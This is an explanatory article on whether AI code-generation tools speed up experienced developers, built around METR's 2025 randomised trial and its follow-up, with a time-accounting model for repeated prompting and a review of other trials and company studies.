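# Does chat-based AI code generation speed up experienced developers, and how much time do repeated prompts cost?

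## Chat-based code generation and how its time is counted

In chat-based code generation, a programmer asks a language model for code in ordinary language and then replies to what it returns. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text and source code, that produces text in answer to a request; ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. The programmer types the request into a web page or a chat panel inside the code editor. A model produces code faster than a person can type it. The dispute is about whether a skilled programmer finishes sooner when the time spent writing the request, waiting, reading the result and asking again is also counted.

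*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. One task was to fix a function in the JavaScript library stdlib that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it returned a separate sentence for every exclamation mark. The developer estimated that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The developer was then assigned by coin flip to work without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

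If the coin had landed the other way, the developer might have described the fault in a chat, waited, read the proposed fix, found that it handled "!!!" but not "?!?!", pointed this out, waited again and read a second version. This might or might not have fit within 24 minutes. One task cannot settle the question, because a developer repeating it would already be familiar with the problem.

In the METR trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use the AI tools of early 2025. But one developer in METR's follow-up trial described keeping certain tasks out of the study because AI could finish them in two hours and they would take 20 hours by hand.

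### Autocomplete, chat and coding agents

People confuse three kinds of tool in this debate. The first, autocomplete, suggests code while the programmer types, without a written request. If someone starts a function called `add_two_numbers` that takes `a` and `b`, it suggests the line that returns `a + b`. Programmers sometimes steer it by writing a comment or some code purely to get the suggestion they want. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), a study of how people work with a code-suggestion tool, lists this as a separate activity called "prompt crafting."

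In chat-based code generation, the programmer starts by writing a request. On a web page, the model works from what the programmer pastes in, and the programmer copies the answer back into the project. A chat panel in an editor reduces this copying and pasting. In Cursor, the editor most developers in the METR trial used, the model can read the project's files and highlight its changes in place for the programmer to accept or reject.

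A coding agent is a model that uses tools to search files, edit code and run commands. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into sessions, requests and steps. A session holds one or more requests from the user, and each request starts a loop of steps in which the model reasons, calls tools and reads the results until it returns a final answer. The researchers logged about 4,300 sessions by 43 developers, including themselves, between September 2025 and June 2026. The developers used two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The average request took 4.3 minutes, 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls, but a few very long requests raised these averages, and half of all requests involved two tool calls or fewer.

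The line between chat and agent tools has blurred, and Cursor has merged its once separate chat and agent modes. The distinction matters less for counting time than it may seem, because people also instruct agents by chat. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from open-source developers, in which user prompts alternate with agent responses, typically over several exchanges. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 sessions in AI code editors, in which developers rarely specified a task upfront and instead refined the request as they went.

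The natural unit for counting this time is the round, in which the programmer writes a prompt, waits for the output and checks it. Zhu and colleagues' "request" and Baumann and colleagues' "turn" mean nearly the same thing. A corrective prompt is one sent because the last output was wrong, incomplete or unwanted, and it starts another round. A round with an agent has the same steps, but the wait can run to minutes, and the output may be changes across several files where a chat reply would have been a single function.

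### The time account

The time a task takes with AI is then a short sum:

$$T_{\text{AI}} = n\,(p + w + c) + f + h$$

Here $n$ is the number of rounds, and $p$, $w$ and $c$ are the average minutes per round of prompting, waiting and checking. Final clean-up is $f$, the editing that the programmer does on code worth keeping. The last term, $h$, is work done by hand after giving up on the model, and it is zero when the model's code ends up in use. Without AI the account reads:

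$$T_{\text{alone}} = \text{thinking} + \text{looking things up} + \text{writing} + \text{debugging}$$

In an invented but ordinary example, a task takes 40 minutes by hand. Each round of prompting takes 10 minutes, with two to write the prompt, three to wait and five to check the output, and the final clean-up takes five. If the first output is good, the task takes 15 minutes. With three rounds it takes 35 minutes, which still saves five, but with four it takes 45, which is five longer than working by hand. Giving up after two rounds and starting from scratch by hand takes 60 minutes in total, or somewhat less if the failed attempts taught the programmer something about the problem. The time saved falls to zero at three and a half rounds here, and that number depends as much on how long the task takes by hand as on the model.

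The same account limits the possible speedup, as Lijo (2026) states formally in *Counting the Bandages*. Even a model that is never wrong cannot speed up a task by more than the unaided time divided by the time spent specifying, waiting and checking. In the example, the limit is 40 divided by 10, or a factor of four.

*GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks from many occupations, reports the time needed both to produce work and to review it. An expert needed 404 minutes for the average task, and GPT-5 produced its version about 90 times faster. But an expert took 109 minutes to assess a deliverable, and graders preferred GPT-5's version to the human one only 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% by hand, using GPT-5 is 1.12 times as fast as working unaided. That assumption is pessimistic, since many losing outputs were usable or needed only small repairs.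 Still, most of the gap between 90 and 1.12 comes from reviewing and redoing the work, which is left out when only the model is timed.

One choice that changes the result is whether to count time spent waiting for the AI, and studies differ on this. A programmer who answers a colleague while the agent runs has put those minutes to use, though they still add to the time the task takes. METR (2026) reported that some developers in its follow-up trial found it hard to say how much time they had spent on a task, because they did unrelated work while the agent ran. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) instead gave each participant eight hours of "active human time."

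Studies also have to choose when to stop the clock. Becker and colleagues counted the work up to the pull request (the proposed change that a developer submits to a project for review) and the fixes reviewers asked for afterwards. A study that stops at the first working version leaves out those fixes, so developers who check their work least look faster than they are. In Lijo's example, two analysts get the same AI draft. One spends 34 minutes and corrects two wrong figures, while the other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes, leaving both errors in.

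Researchers can measure the time spent on each activity separately. Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings at a resolution of about ten seconds, with separate labels for prompting an AI system, waiting for it and reviewing its output, as well as for ordinary coding, debugging and reading.

### Converting between measures of speed

Studies report the comparison in at least three forms. The change in completion time is

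$$S = \frac{T_{\text{AI}}}{T_{\text{alone}}} - 1$$

so a minus sign means faster. "Times as fast" is the same ratio turned upside down, $1/(1+S)$. Output in a fixed number of hours rises by the same factor, provided that the programmer spends all of those hours on the kind of work that AI speeds up.

| Change in completion time | Times as fast | A 60-minute task takes | Output in the same hours |
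|---|---|---|---|
| +19% | 0.84 | 71 min | −16% |
| −18% | 1.22 | 49 min | +22% |
| −25% | 1.33 | 45 min | +33% |
| −56% | 2.3 | 26 min | +127% |
| −67% | 3 | 20 min | +200% |

The forms are easy to confuse because "20% faster" can mean either 20% less time, which is 1.25 times the speed, or 1.2 times the speed, which is 17% less time. Becker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they use "speedup" and "slowdown", which are words about rates, for a percentage change in time. The −56% in the table is the best-known early result, but it does not describe chat. It comes from a 2023 trial by Peng and colleagues in which programmers wrote a simple web server with GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool.

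Output figures need the most care because they can rise without any extra work being done. A model can write longer code that does the same thing, and a developer can split one change into several pull requests. Becker and colleagues reviewed field studies that found gains of 14% to 51% in lines of code, commits (saved sets of changes) or pull requests. Those gains would mean time savings of 12% to 34% if the counts rose in proportion to the work done.

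People also change what they work on. METR (2026) imagines an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests, an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request and does nothing for documents. The same work now takes six hours, so the engineer is 1.33 times as fast on it. But if the engineer still splits the day evenly, they finish four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken twelve hours without AI, so they are 1.5 times as fast on the new mix. If only pull requests were counted, output would appear to double. All of these figures are correct, and on METR's assumptions the value of the engineer's work has risen by between 33% and 50%.

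The result also depends on how the times are averaged. If a tool cuts a ten-hour task to five hours and stretches a one-hour task to two, total hours fall from eleven to seven, a saving of 36%. The ratios of new to old time, 0.5 and 2, average 1.25, which looks like a 25% increase in time. Their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1, which indicates no effect. A manager responsible for a payroll probably wants the total. Lijo re-analysed METR's public data and found that the trial's 19% increase in time, which is based on a geometric mean, becomes 24% when total hours are compared.

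### Trials, intervals and selection effects

A developer can do a task for the first time only once, so researchers compare groups. In a randomised trial, chance decides which people or which tasks get AI. In the METR trial, developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and for nearly every task a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. With enough flips, hard and easy tasks are spread roughly evenly across both groups, so any remaining difference in time is due to the AI or to luck.

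METR's follow-up study, which began in August 2025, estimated that AI cut completion time by 18% for developers returning from the first trial. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 38% decrease to a 9% increase, so the data are consistent with either a large speedup or a small slowdown. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated trials.

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. Confidence intervals don't account for it. In the follow-up, 30% to 50% of developers told METR that they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and some people declined to take part for the same reason. The study therefore probably missed the cases where AI helps most. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the earlier trial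 also describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

Usage logs tend to overstate the time AI saves, because people use it where they expect it to help and take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026) estimated time savings from transcripts of coding agents and, for similar reasons, treated the result as a soft upper limit on the true gain.

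The date of a study matters as much as its design, because models improve quickly. One common measure of a model's ability is its time horizon, the length of software task, measured in a human expert's time, at which it succeeds about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, though the interval around the second figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November 2026 the strongest models were well past that. In METR's pilot, people working with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as others got in eight with Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) judged the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. However, when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real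 work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, none met the institute's standard for an employee. The developers in METR's first trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations older than any of these models.

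## The 2025 METR trial in which experienced developers took longer with AI

While the METR trial was running, Becker and colleagues asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning researchers to predict its outcome. On average, both groups expected AI tools to cut task times by almost 40%. Instead, tasks took 19% longer. In *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, Becker (2025) recalls suspecting a fault in the experiment at first, because developers who were free to ignore the tools should not have been slowed down by having access to them.

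### Participants and projects

The 16 participants regularly contribute to large open-source projects. Becker and colleagues found them through professional networks and by writing to active contributors on GitHub. Of the 51 people who filled in a form, about 20 qualified, and several of those left early for unrelated reasons. On average the participants had worked on their project for five years, more than half its lifetime, and had made 1,500 commits to it. They typically ranked about third among its contributors.

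The projects included scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Hugging Face's Transformers library and the main compiler for the Haskell programming language. On average they were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and their reviewers expected a high standard. Someone who has maintained code for five years has little to look up and often knows the fix before starting, so they need less time even without AI, and the time AI can save is mostly typing.

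The researchers paid developers $150 an hour. They decided against a bonus per finished task because it might have tempted developers to split up their work or lower their standards. Becker acknowledges that developers paid by the hour gain nothing by finishing early. But the rate was the same with and without AI, so it would distort the comparison only if developers dawdled more in one condition, and Becker saw no sign of dawdling in the screen recordings.

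### Assigning and timing the tasks

Each developer listed real work waiting on their project, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and tried to split anything likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and in the second half of the trial they also rated how familiar the work was. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI only after these steps. If developers had defined their tasks after the assignment, they might have chosen bigger or easier ones when AI was available, which would have made the two groups of tasks no longer comparable.

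When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. When it was not, they could use search engines but no generative tools, including autocomplete that relies on a language model. They reported how many minutes they had actively worked before and after the review of their pull request. This included time spent on fixes after the review but not time spent waiting for a reviewer.

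The developers finished 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They could use AI on 136 of them but not on the other 110. Assigning tasks by fair coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. They did most of the work in February and March 2025.

Thirteen developers received a subscription to Cursor Pro, and the other three already had one. Each had a 30-minute introductory call, in which they had to show that they could prompt Cursor's agent to edit a file in their own project, accept the change and undo it. The researchers later emailed tips when a recording showed an easy way to improve, such as pointing the agent to the relevant files.

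On the recorded tasks with AI allowed, developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 34%, its slower "thinking" mode on 25%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 23% and GPT-4o on 11%. They used Cursor's agent on 55% of all AI-allowed tasks, its chat on 48%, and autocomplete on the vast majority. The trial tested these tools together, so its result can't isolate the effect of chat.

The trial also tested the effect of allowing AI rather than using it. In about one in six of the recorded tasks where AI was allowed, the developer never prompted a model. If allowing AI didn't change how long those tasks took, the other tasks accounted for the whole increase and took about 23% longer.

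### The estimate

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with a log-linear regression, a method that fits an equation to the logarithms of the task times:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AI}_i + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the time that task $i$ took, and $\text{AI}_i$ is 1 if the developer could use AI on it and 0 if not. $\hat{T}_i$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the variation the equation doesn't explain. On a log scale, a 20% increase is the same size for a ten-minute task as for a four-hour one, so long tasks don't dominate the estimate. $\beta$ is the average difference in log time between the two conditions, and $e^{\beta}-1$ converts it into a percentage. A 19% increase corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.17.

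The equation includes the forecast as a measure of difficulty. Some tasks took minutes and others took hours, so coin flips could easily put more of the long tasks in one group. Someone comparing raw times would then mistake harder work for an effect of AI. The forecasts were good enough to correct for this. Their correlation with actual time was 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it, where 1 is a perfect match. Developers also made the forecasts before the coin flip, so its outcome could not have influenced them. Accounting for difficulty removes a lot of noise, which narrows the confidence interval.

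Tasks took an estimated 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Tasks with AI allowed took longer at nearly every point in the distribution, from the quickest to the slowest, so the slowdown was not caused by a few very slow tasks. When the effect was estimated separately for each developer, three-quarters were slower with AI.

Dividing the average time with AI by the average time without it gives a much larger increase, 34%. Part of the difference exists because the tasks assigned to AI happened to be somewhat harder. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others, and a gap of that size often arises by chance. Scaling the AI times down in proportion reduces the increase to about 22%. The regression also corrects for difficulty, and because it uses logarithms, a few very long tasks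 affect it less than they affect an average.

Recht (2025), a machine-learning researcher, objects to this kind of modelling in *Are developers finally out of a job*. Recht argues that no one can extract a precise speedup from such a design, and that the best summary would be the mean and spread of the times in each condition. Recht suggested that METR release the raw times, and METR has published the dataset. The plain means also show developers taking longer with AI, so this criticism bears more on the precision of the 19% estimate than on its direction.

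The slowdown estimate may be less precise than its confidence interval suggests. The interval was calculated as if each task were independent evidence, although all the tasks came from only 16 developers. When Becker and colleagues resampled developers first and then each developer's tasks, the interval became somewhat wider. The original interval starts at +2%, so it would not have to widen much to include zero. METR considered leading its announcement with the developers' overestimates of their own speed, for which the evidence was stronger, but decided that the measured slowdown also deserved a plain statement.

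### Where the time went

To see how developers spent their time, Becker and colleagues had people with programming experience label 143 hours of video, about 29% of all the hours worked. They then discarded videos that showed forbidden AI use, were broken for more than a tenth of their length, or differed in length by more than 20% from the time the developer had reported. That left 74 videos totalling 84 hours, 44 of them from tasks with AI allowed.

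With AI allowed, developers spent smaller shares of their time writing code and reading or searching for information. They spent about 4% of their time waiting for the model, about 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output, and some time writing prompts. They also spent a somewhat larger share of their time with no activity on the screen. The usable recordings average about 68 minutes, so a task of that length would include about three minutes of waiting and six of reviewing and cleaning up.

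Waiting and reviewing alone cannot account for the slowdown. If a task takes 19% longer with AI, the extra time is 16% of the total time spent on it (0.19 / 1.19 = 0.16), but waiting and reviewing add up to 13%. Developers also saved some time on coding and searching, so the new activities together must have taken more than 16%. Prompting, idle time and work on failed attempts must therefore have taken a good deal of time as well.

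The labels do not fully show the time lost to failed attempts. The labellers counted time as cleaning up AI code only if the developer kept most of that code. If the developer discarded it and started again, they labelled the time "writing code", as they did on tasks without AI. This rewriting is the $h$ in the time account, and the figures do not separate it from ordinary coding. The sample also leans towards short tasks because the labellers started with the shorter videos. In addition, many developers did not record small fixes after review.

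### Possible causes

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, using the recordings, surveys, interviews and comparisons between subgroups. They judged that five probably contributed and six probably did not, and that the evidence on the other ten was unclear. Many of the subgroups are small, and the researchers call the whole analysis speculative.

Over-optimism about AI is one of the five factors, and it explains what puzzled Becker, which was how an optional tool could slow developers down. Developers who knew that AI was slowing them down would stop using it. Before the trial, these developers expected AI to save them at least a fifth of their time, and afterward they believed it had, so they had no reason to stop.

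Another factor is how well the developers knew their own projects. Becker explains that an expert who already knows the solution only has to type it, so describing it to a model first adds work. The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers rated as familiar. Becker also points to jobs with connected parts. A model may do the first part faster than a person but be unable to do the second, which depends on knowing how the first was done. The person then has to reconstruct what the model did before continuing, and may be better off doing both parts alone.

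The size and age of the projects probably added to the slowdown. One developer found that AI had made strange changes elsewhere in the code, which took time to find and remove, and judged that it had introduced as many errors as it had fixed. Much of what maintainers know about such projects is also not written down. They might know, for example, that an odd-looking line has to stay because old data depends on it. The model has no access to that knowledge, and explaining all of it in a prompt is hard. One developer compared AI to a new contributor who doesn't know where in the code a change belongs.

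The last of the five is unreliable output. Becker and colleagues found that developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated. When they rejected one, they either tried again with a different prompt or gave up. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid everything and wrote the solution by hand. Developers also spent time on the code they accepted. Three-quarters said they read every line of it, 56% said they often had to make major changes, and all said they had to modify it. Becker suggests that a model might have to be right 95% to 99% of the time before developers could accept its suggestions without careful checking, though the trial did not measure this.

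The researchers left open some explanations that would change the meaning of the result. One is that developers may have done more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. Developers who said that AI had enlarged their tasks also slowed down less than the others, though they should have slowed down more if this explanation were right.

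Alternatively, developers may have accepted a slower pace because the work was easier. One said that tasks felt like less effort with AI, though another noticed no difference. After the trial and its payments ended, 69% of the participants kept using Cursor. They were probably getting some benefit from it, which measuring time would miss if that benefit was comfort.

The trial may also have encouraged developers to overuse AI. Several said that taking part sometimes led them to use it where it didn't help. However, developers who described their AI use as normal slowed down by a similar amount.

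### Checks on the result

Developers reported their own times and chose which tasks to finish, and either could have produced a false slowdown. Becker and colleagues tested for this by re-estimating the effect in several ways.

| Version of the analysis | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | +19% |
| Leaving out 25 early tasks that the researchers randomised in a different way | +20% |
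| Length of the screen recordings in place of reported time | +25% |
| Reported time, for the same recorded tasks | +24% |
| Only developers who used comparable editors with and without AI | +24% |
| Only developers who finished every task they had committed to | +21% |
| Extreme assumptions about tasks that reviewers had not yet seen | +14% to +23% |
| Plain ratio of average times | +34% |

The comparison with the recordings is the most reassuring of these checks, because the developers' reported times and the recordings give nearly the same result. The two results would have differed if developers had misremembered their times in favour of one condition.

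Developers left few tasks unfinished. They failed to complete seven tasks without AI and six with it, and deliberately dropped another 24, 11 of them because the work turned out to be too hard. If they had dropped hard tasks because they couldn't use AI, work without AI would have looked faster than it was. Developers told the researchers that they had not done this, and a manual review of the dropped tasks supported their account.

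No one had reviewed 27 of the tasks by the end of the trial. For the main estimate, the researchers assumed that fixes after review would take the average time for each condition, which was 15 minutes with AI and nine without. They also tested two extreme assumptions, first an hour of fixes for one condition and none for the other, then the reverse. Tasks with AI still took longer in both cases.

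Rule-breaking had little effect. Developers used AI in three of the 54 labelled recordings of tasks where it was forbidden, at least once by accident. The researchers had already removed one developer for widespread cheating in a first batch of tasks.

These checks make it unlikely that a quirk of timing or arithmetic produced the slowdown. But they all use the same 16 people and the same projects, so they can't show whether other maintainers would also have been slower with AI.

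### Whether the participants lacked practice

One prominent public explanation for the slowdown is that the participants had not learned to use their tools. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, the software engineer Simon Willison suggests that AI-assisted development takes so long to learn that people slow down while learning it. Before the trial, 44% of the developers had used Cursor and 56% had not, though the article mistakenly gives 44% as the share who had not. Of all the developers, 93% had used tools like ChatGPT, and most had spent tens to hundreds of hours with language models. On his own blog, however, Willison (2025) gives the most weight to the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects.

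Comparisons within the trial give little support to the idea that AI slowed developers down because they were still learning to use it. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown for developers with and without prior Cursor experience. The slowdown also did not change meaningfully when they excluded up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI, which should have been the slowest if learning were the cause.

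The exception was the one developer with more than 50 hours of experience in Cursor, who finished tasks in roughly 25% less time with AI. The Pragmatic Engineer reported that this developer, Quentin Anthony, had gained 38% in speed. That is equivalent to 28% less time, so it may be the same result. Anthony described using language models only for work they handle reliably, such as writing tests, and strictly limiting the time spent with them.

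After publication, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, told the researchers that they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours, not the lower figure they had first reported. Becker and colleagues note in a footnote that with both developers in the group, the gain falls from roughly 25% to about zero. In *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, Becker (2025) adds that this developer already used Cursor as their main editor in 2024 and had logged 140 hours in time-tracking software, but had cautiously reported 50. A listener replied that Anthony might also have understated his hours, in which case the gains might begin at a higher number of hours. Becker agreed that this was plausible.

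Two people are too few to show whether such a threshold exists or where it lies. The same listener recalled a Meta presentation in which developers became slower after receiving coding agents and then faster, over three or perhaps six months. The METR trial could not have detected that pattern, because the researchers capped paid work at around 40 hours per person. Becker doubts that lack of practice explains much of the slowdown, mainly because the developers' prompts in the recordings looked reasonable and some participants used Cursor better than Becker did, but considers the question open.

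The evidence therefore makes it less likely that the participants were beginners who needed a few more days with the tool. It provides little information about people who have spent a year reorganising their work around AI.

### How far the result applies

Becker and colleagues say their evidence does not show that AI fails to speed up most software developers, since few developers maintain decade-old projects that they know by heart. They consider their results compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also draw no conclusions about work outside software, developers with much more AI experience, or better ways of using the same models. Cursor typically had the models generate no more than a few thousand tokens (word fragments) at a time. Generating many attempts and having the model pick the best might have worked better, but nobody in the trial did this.

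Some developers in the trial were faster with AI, and its effect also varied by task. AI did not slow developers down on the third of tasks where they had forecast the largest time savings, which were at least a third. The slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank, so developers could partly tell which tasks suited AI, even though they were wrong about its overall effect. If they had used AI only where they forecast the largest savings, they might have avoided most of the slowdown, though these subgroups are too small to give a reliable figure for any one kind of task.

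The models were also close to doing more of the work. In preliminary tests on several of the same projects, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet without human help could often write the core of a solution, but they typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A maintainer has to fix these problems before anyone can merge the change, so a model that learned to avoid them would remove work that the participants had to do on many tasks.

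In METR's follow-up trial, which used later tools, developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less.

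## What other trials and company records show

Most randomised trials before METR's found that programmers worked faster or produced more with AI. These trials, which people often cite against the METR result, mostly tested autocomplete rather than chat, and one of the best known counted finished work instead of timing it.

### Trials from 2022 to 2024

The −56% figure comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), which reports a trial run in May and June 2022. The researchers hired 95 professional programmers through the freelancing site Upwork and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, the autocomplete version of GitHub Copilot. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that read the text of a request and returned the text of a reply. The starting project came with twelve tests, and the clock ran from when a programmer copied the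 project until their code first passed all twelve. Among those who finished, programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161. The 95% interval for the saving ran from 21% to 89%.

Several features of this trial favoured a large gain. Programmers built a standalone server, so they didn't have to fit it into existing code or satisfy a reviewer, and they knew from the tests when they were finished. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Recorded times included breaks. The four longest times, all above five hours, came from programmers without Copilot, although the result held when the researchers excluded those times. Participants averaged six years of coding experience, and the less experienced seemed to gain more, though the evidence for this was weak.

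Paradis and colleagues (2024) ran a trial at Google that was closer to ordinary work. According to Engineering Enablement's *How much does AI impact development speed?*, a newsletter summary of the trial, 96 full-time engineers did one complex task in the company's own development environment. They were randomly assigned to work with or without three AI features, including code completion. Engineers with the features were about 21% faster. The trial tested the three together, so it can't show what any one of them contributed.

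Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2026) measured output instead of time in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. They combined experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each company gave a random part of its staff early or exclusive access to Copilot's code completions. According to MIT Sloan, the comparison lasted seven months at Microsoft and four at Accenture, while at the third company some teams started up to six weeks before others. The experiments took place in 2022 and 2023, and InfoQ (2024) reports that they used a version of Copilot based on GPT-3.5.

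Developers with access completed 26% more tasks a week, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports smaller increases in weekly pull requests, of 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture. These estimates are imprecise because many developers who received access did not use it.

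Reviews often group Cui and colleagues' result with the two timed trials. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists all three as speedups of 21% to 56% on isolated tasks. But Cui and colleagues counted the work developers finished each week at their normal jobs, so their 26% increase equals a 21% time saving only if developers' hours and kind of work stayed the same.

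Only one of these early experiments compared chat with autocomplete. Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Significant Productivity Gains Through Programming with Large Language Models*, had 24 programmers solve Python tasks with Copilot's autocomplete, a conversational system built on GPT-3, or only a web browser. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, count this study among the experiments in which people finished faster with AI. That is some support for chat on short tasks, but 24 people are too few to show which form of help is faster, and GPT-3 is far weaker than the models developers use now.

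### METR's experiment with late-2025 tools

METR's follow-up trial began in August 2025, when coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. METR recruited 57 developers, ten from the first trial and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. They had a median of ten years' experience. The new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. The procedure was much the same, but METR paid $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate.

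The 18% time saving for the returning developers had a 95% interval from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown, and the 4% saving for the new developers had one from a 15% saving to a 9% slowdown. Both intervals include zero, so neither group's result on its own shows a definite saving.

The change since the first trial is harder to attribute to luck. By a rough calculation from the two published intervals, the gap between +19% and the returning developers' −18% is about 2.3 standard errors, and a gap that large would occur by chance about once in forty times. But only 10 of the 16 original developers came back, so some of the change may come from who returned.

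METR considers the data an unreliable measure of how much AI now helps, and thinks it probably understates the gain. The main reason is that more developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI, even when paid to do tasks of their own choosing.

Between 30% and 50% of developers held back some tasks, which could also have changed the estimate a great deal. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI cuts the time by 5% on six of them and 60% on the other four. AI saves 27% of the total time. If the developer holds back those four because they would be painful to do without AI, the trial measures a saving of only 5%. METR notes that this selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

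Developers were also less likely to finish a task if it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandoned the longest ones, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look faster than it was. The lower pay may also have driven some people away, though METR's interviews and surveys suggested that higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

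The remaining problems do not bias the estimate in a clear direction. Work is hard to time while an agent runs in the background, since developers can count the wait towards both tasks or neither. Developers also reported that their work with AI differed in quality, or in how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, so the work done with and without AI was not always equivalent.

In an outside reanalysis of METR's published data, tasks took about 6% less time with AI across all developers. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. When the effect was estimated separately for each developer, the largest saving was 25%. In a deliberately generous scenario, where half of all developers and tasks were missing and the missing ones resembled the best cases in the data, the saving rose to about 20%.

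That scenario still uses only tasks developers were willing to do by hand. If the missing tasks were more like the one a developer expected to take two hours with AI and 20 without, the true saving would be larger. The data cannot show how common such tasks are.

METR listed several ways to redesign the experiment, each with a drawback. Shorter, better-paid studies might persuade people to accept the rules. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout would remove the temptation to hold back particular tasks, but more people would refuse to take part, and the comparison would be less precise. Giving everyone the same fixed task would avoid both kinds of task selection, but researchers wouldn't learn about the work developers would have chosen.

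### Randomised trials published in 2026

An August 2026 trial dealt with the refusal problem differently, by telling participants only at login which AI tools they would have. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) registered an experiment with 6,806 employees of a large Indian IT company, about 4,250 of them developers or technical experts and the rest from departments such as sales. The company withdrew everyone's AI tools without notice, and participants were assigned no AI, Copilot with a weaker Claude model, or Copilot with a choice of models that included stronger ones. Because they learned their assignment only at login, being assigned no AI could not lead anyone to stay away.

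Participants worked on two blocks of seven programming tasks, with three and a half hours for each block, and hidden tests scored their code. In one block they received a formal specification, and in the other they had to extract the same requirements from an interview with a non-technical client. Comparing the blocks will show whether AI helps less when developers must first work out the requirements. The researchers removed any task that the strongest model solved on its first attempt when given the specification, so the experiment will provide little evidence about work that takes a single prompt. The registration contains no results, and the eventual results will be scores for a fixed amount of time, not completion times.

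*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial in which 54 computer science students, with about five years of coding experience, built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. One group had an agent that edited their files directly. The other had a chatbot that could not see their code and would only supply generic snippets of up to five lines. Both ran on GPT-4.1, an older model. Students with the agent finished sooner, met more of the requirements and sent about six prompts on average, compared with about twelve in the chatbot group, but they understood their own code less well afterwards. The trial probably exaggerates the difference between an agent and normal chat, because an ordinary chat model would have written whole functions.

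Anthropic ran a randomised trial on whether software developers still learn when AI helps them. PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* reports that 52 engineers used a Python library that was new to them, with or without AI. Those with AI finished only marginally faster, though one might expect a large saving on unfamiliar code. They averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had just used, against 67% for those who worked by hand. The trial tested learning rather than routine work, so engineers without a quiz ahead of them might have worked differently.

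### Microsoft's command-line agents

Company records cover far more work than any trial, but the developers usually choose when to use AI. Researchers therefore have to estimate what those developers would have produced without it.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues at Microsoft studied the company's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that developers instruct by typing in a terminal. The study followed engineers who started using either tool in the second week of January 2026. The researchers fitted a statistical model to 461 days of earlier records to estimate how these engineers' daily count of merged pull requests moved with that of engineers who never used the tools. They then used the non-users' later counts to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without the agents.

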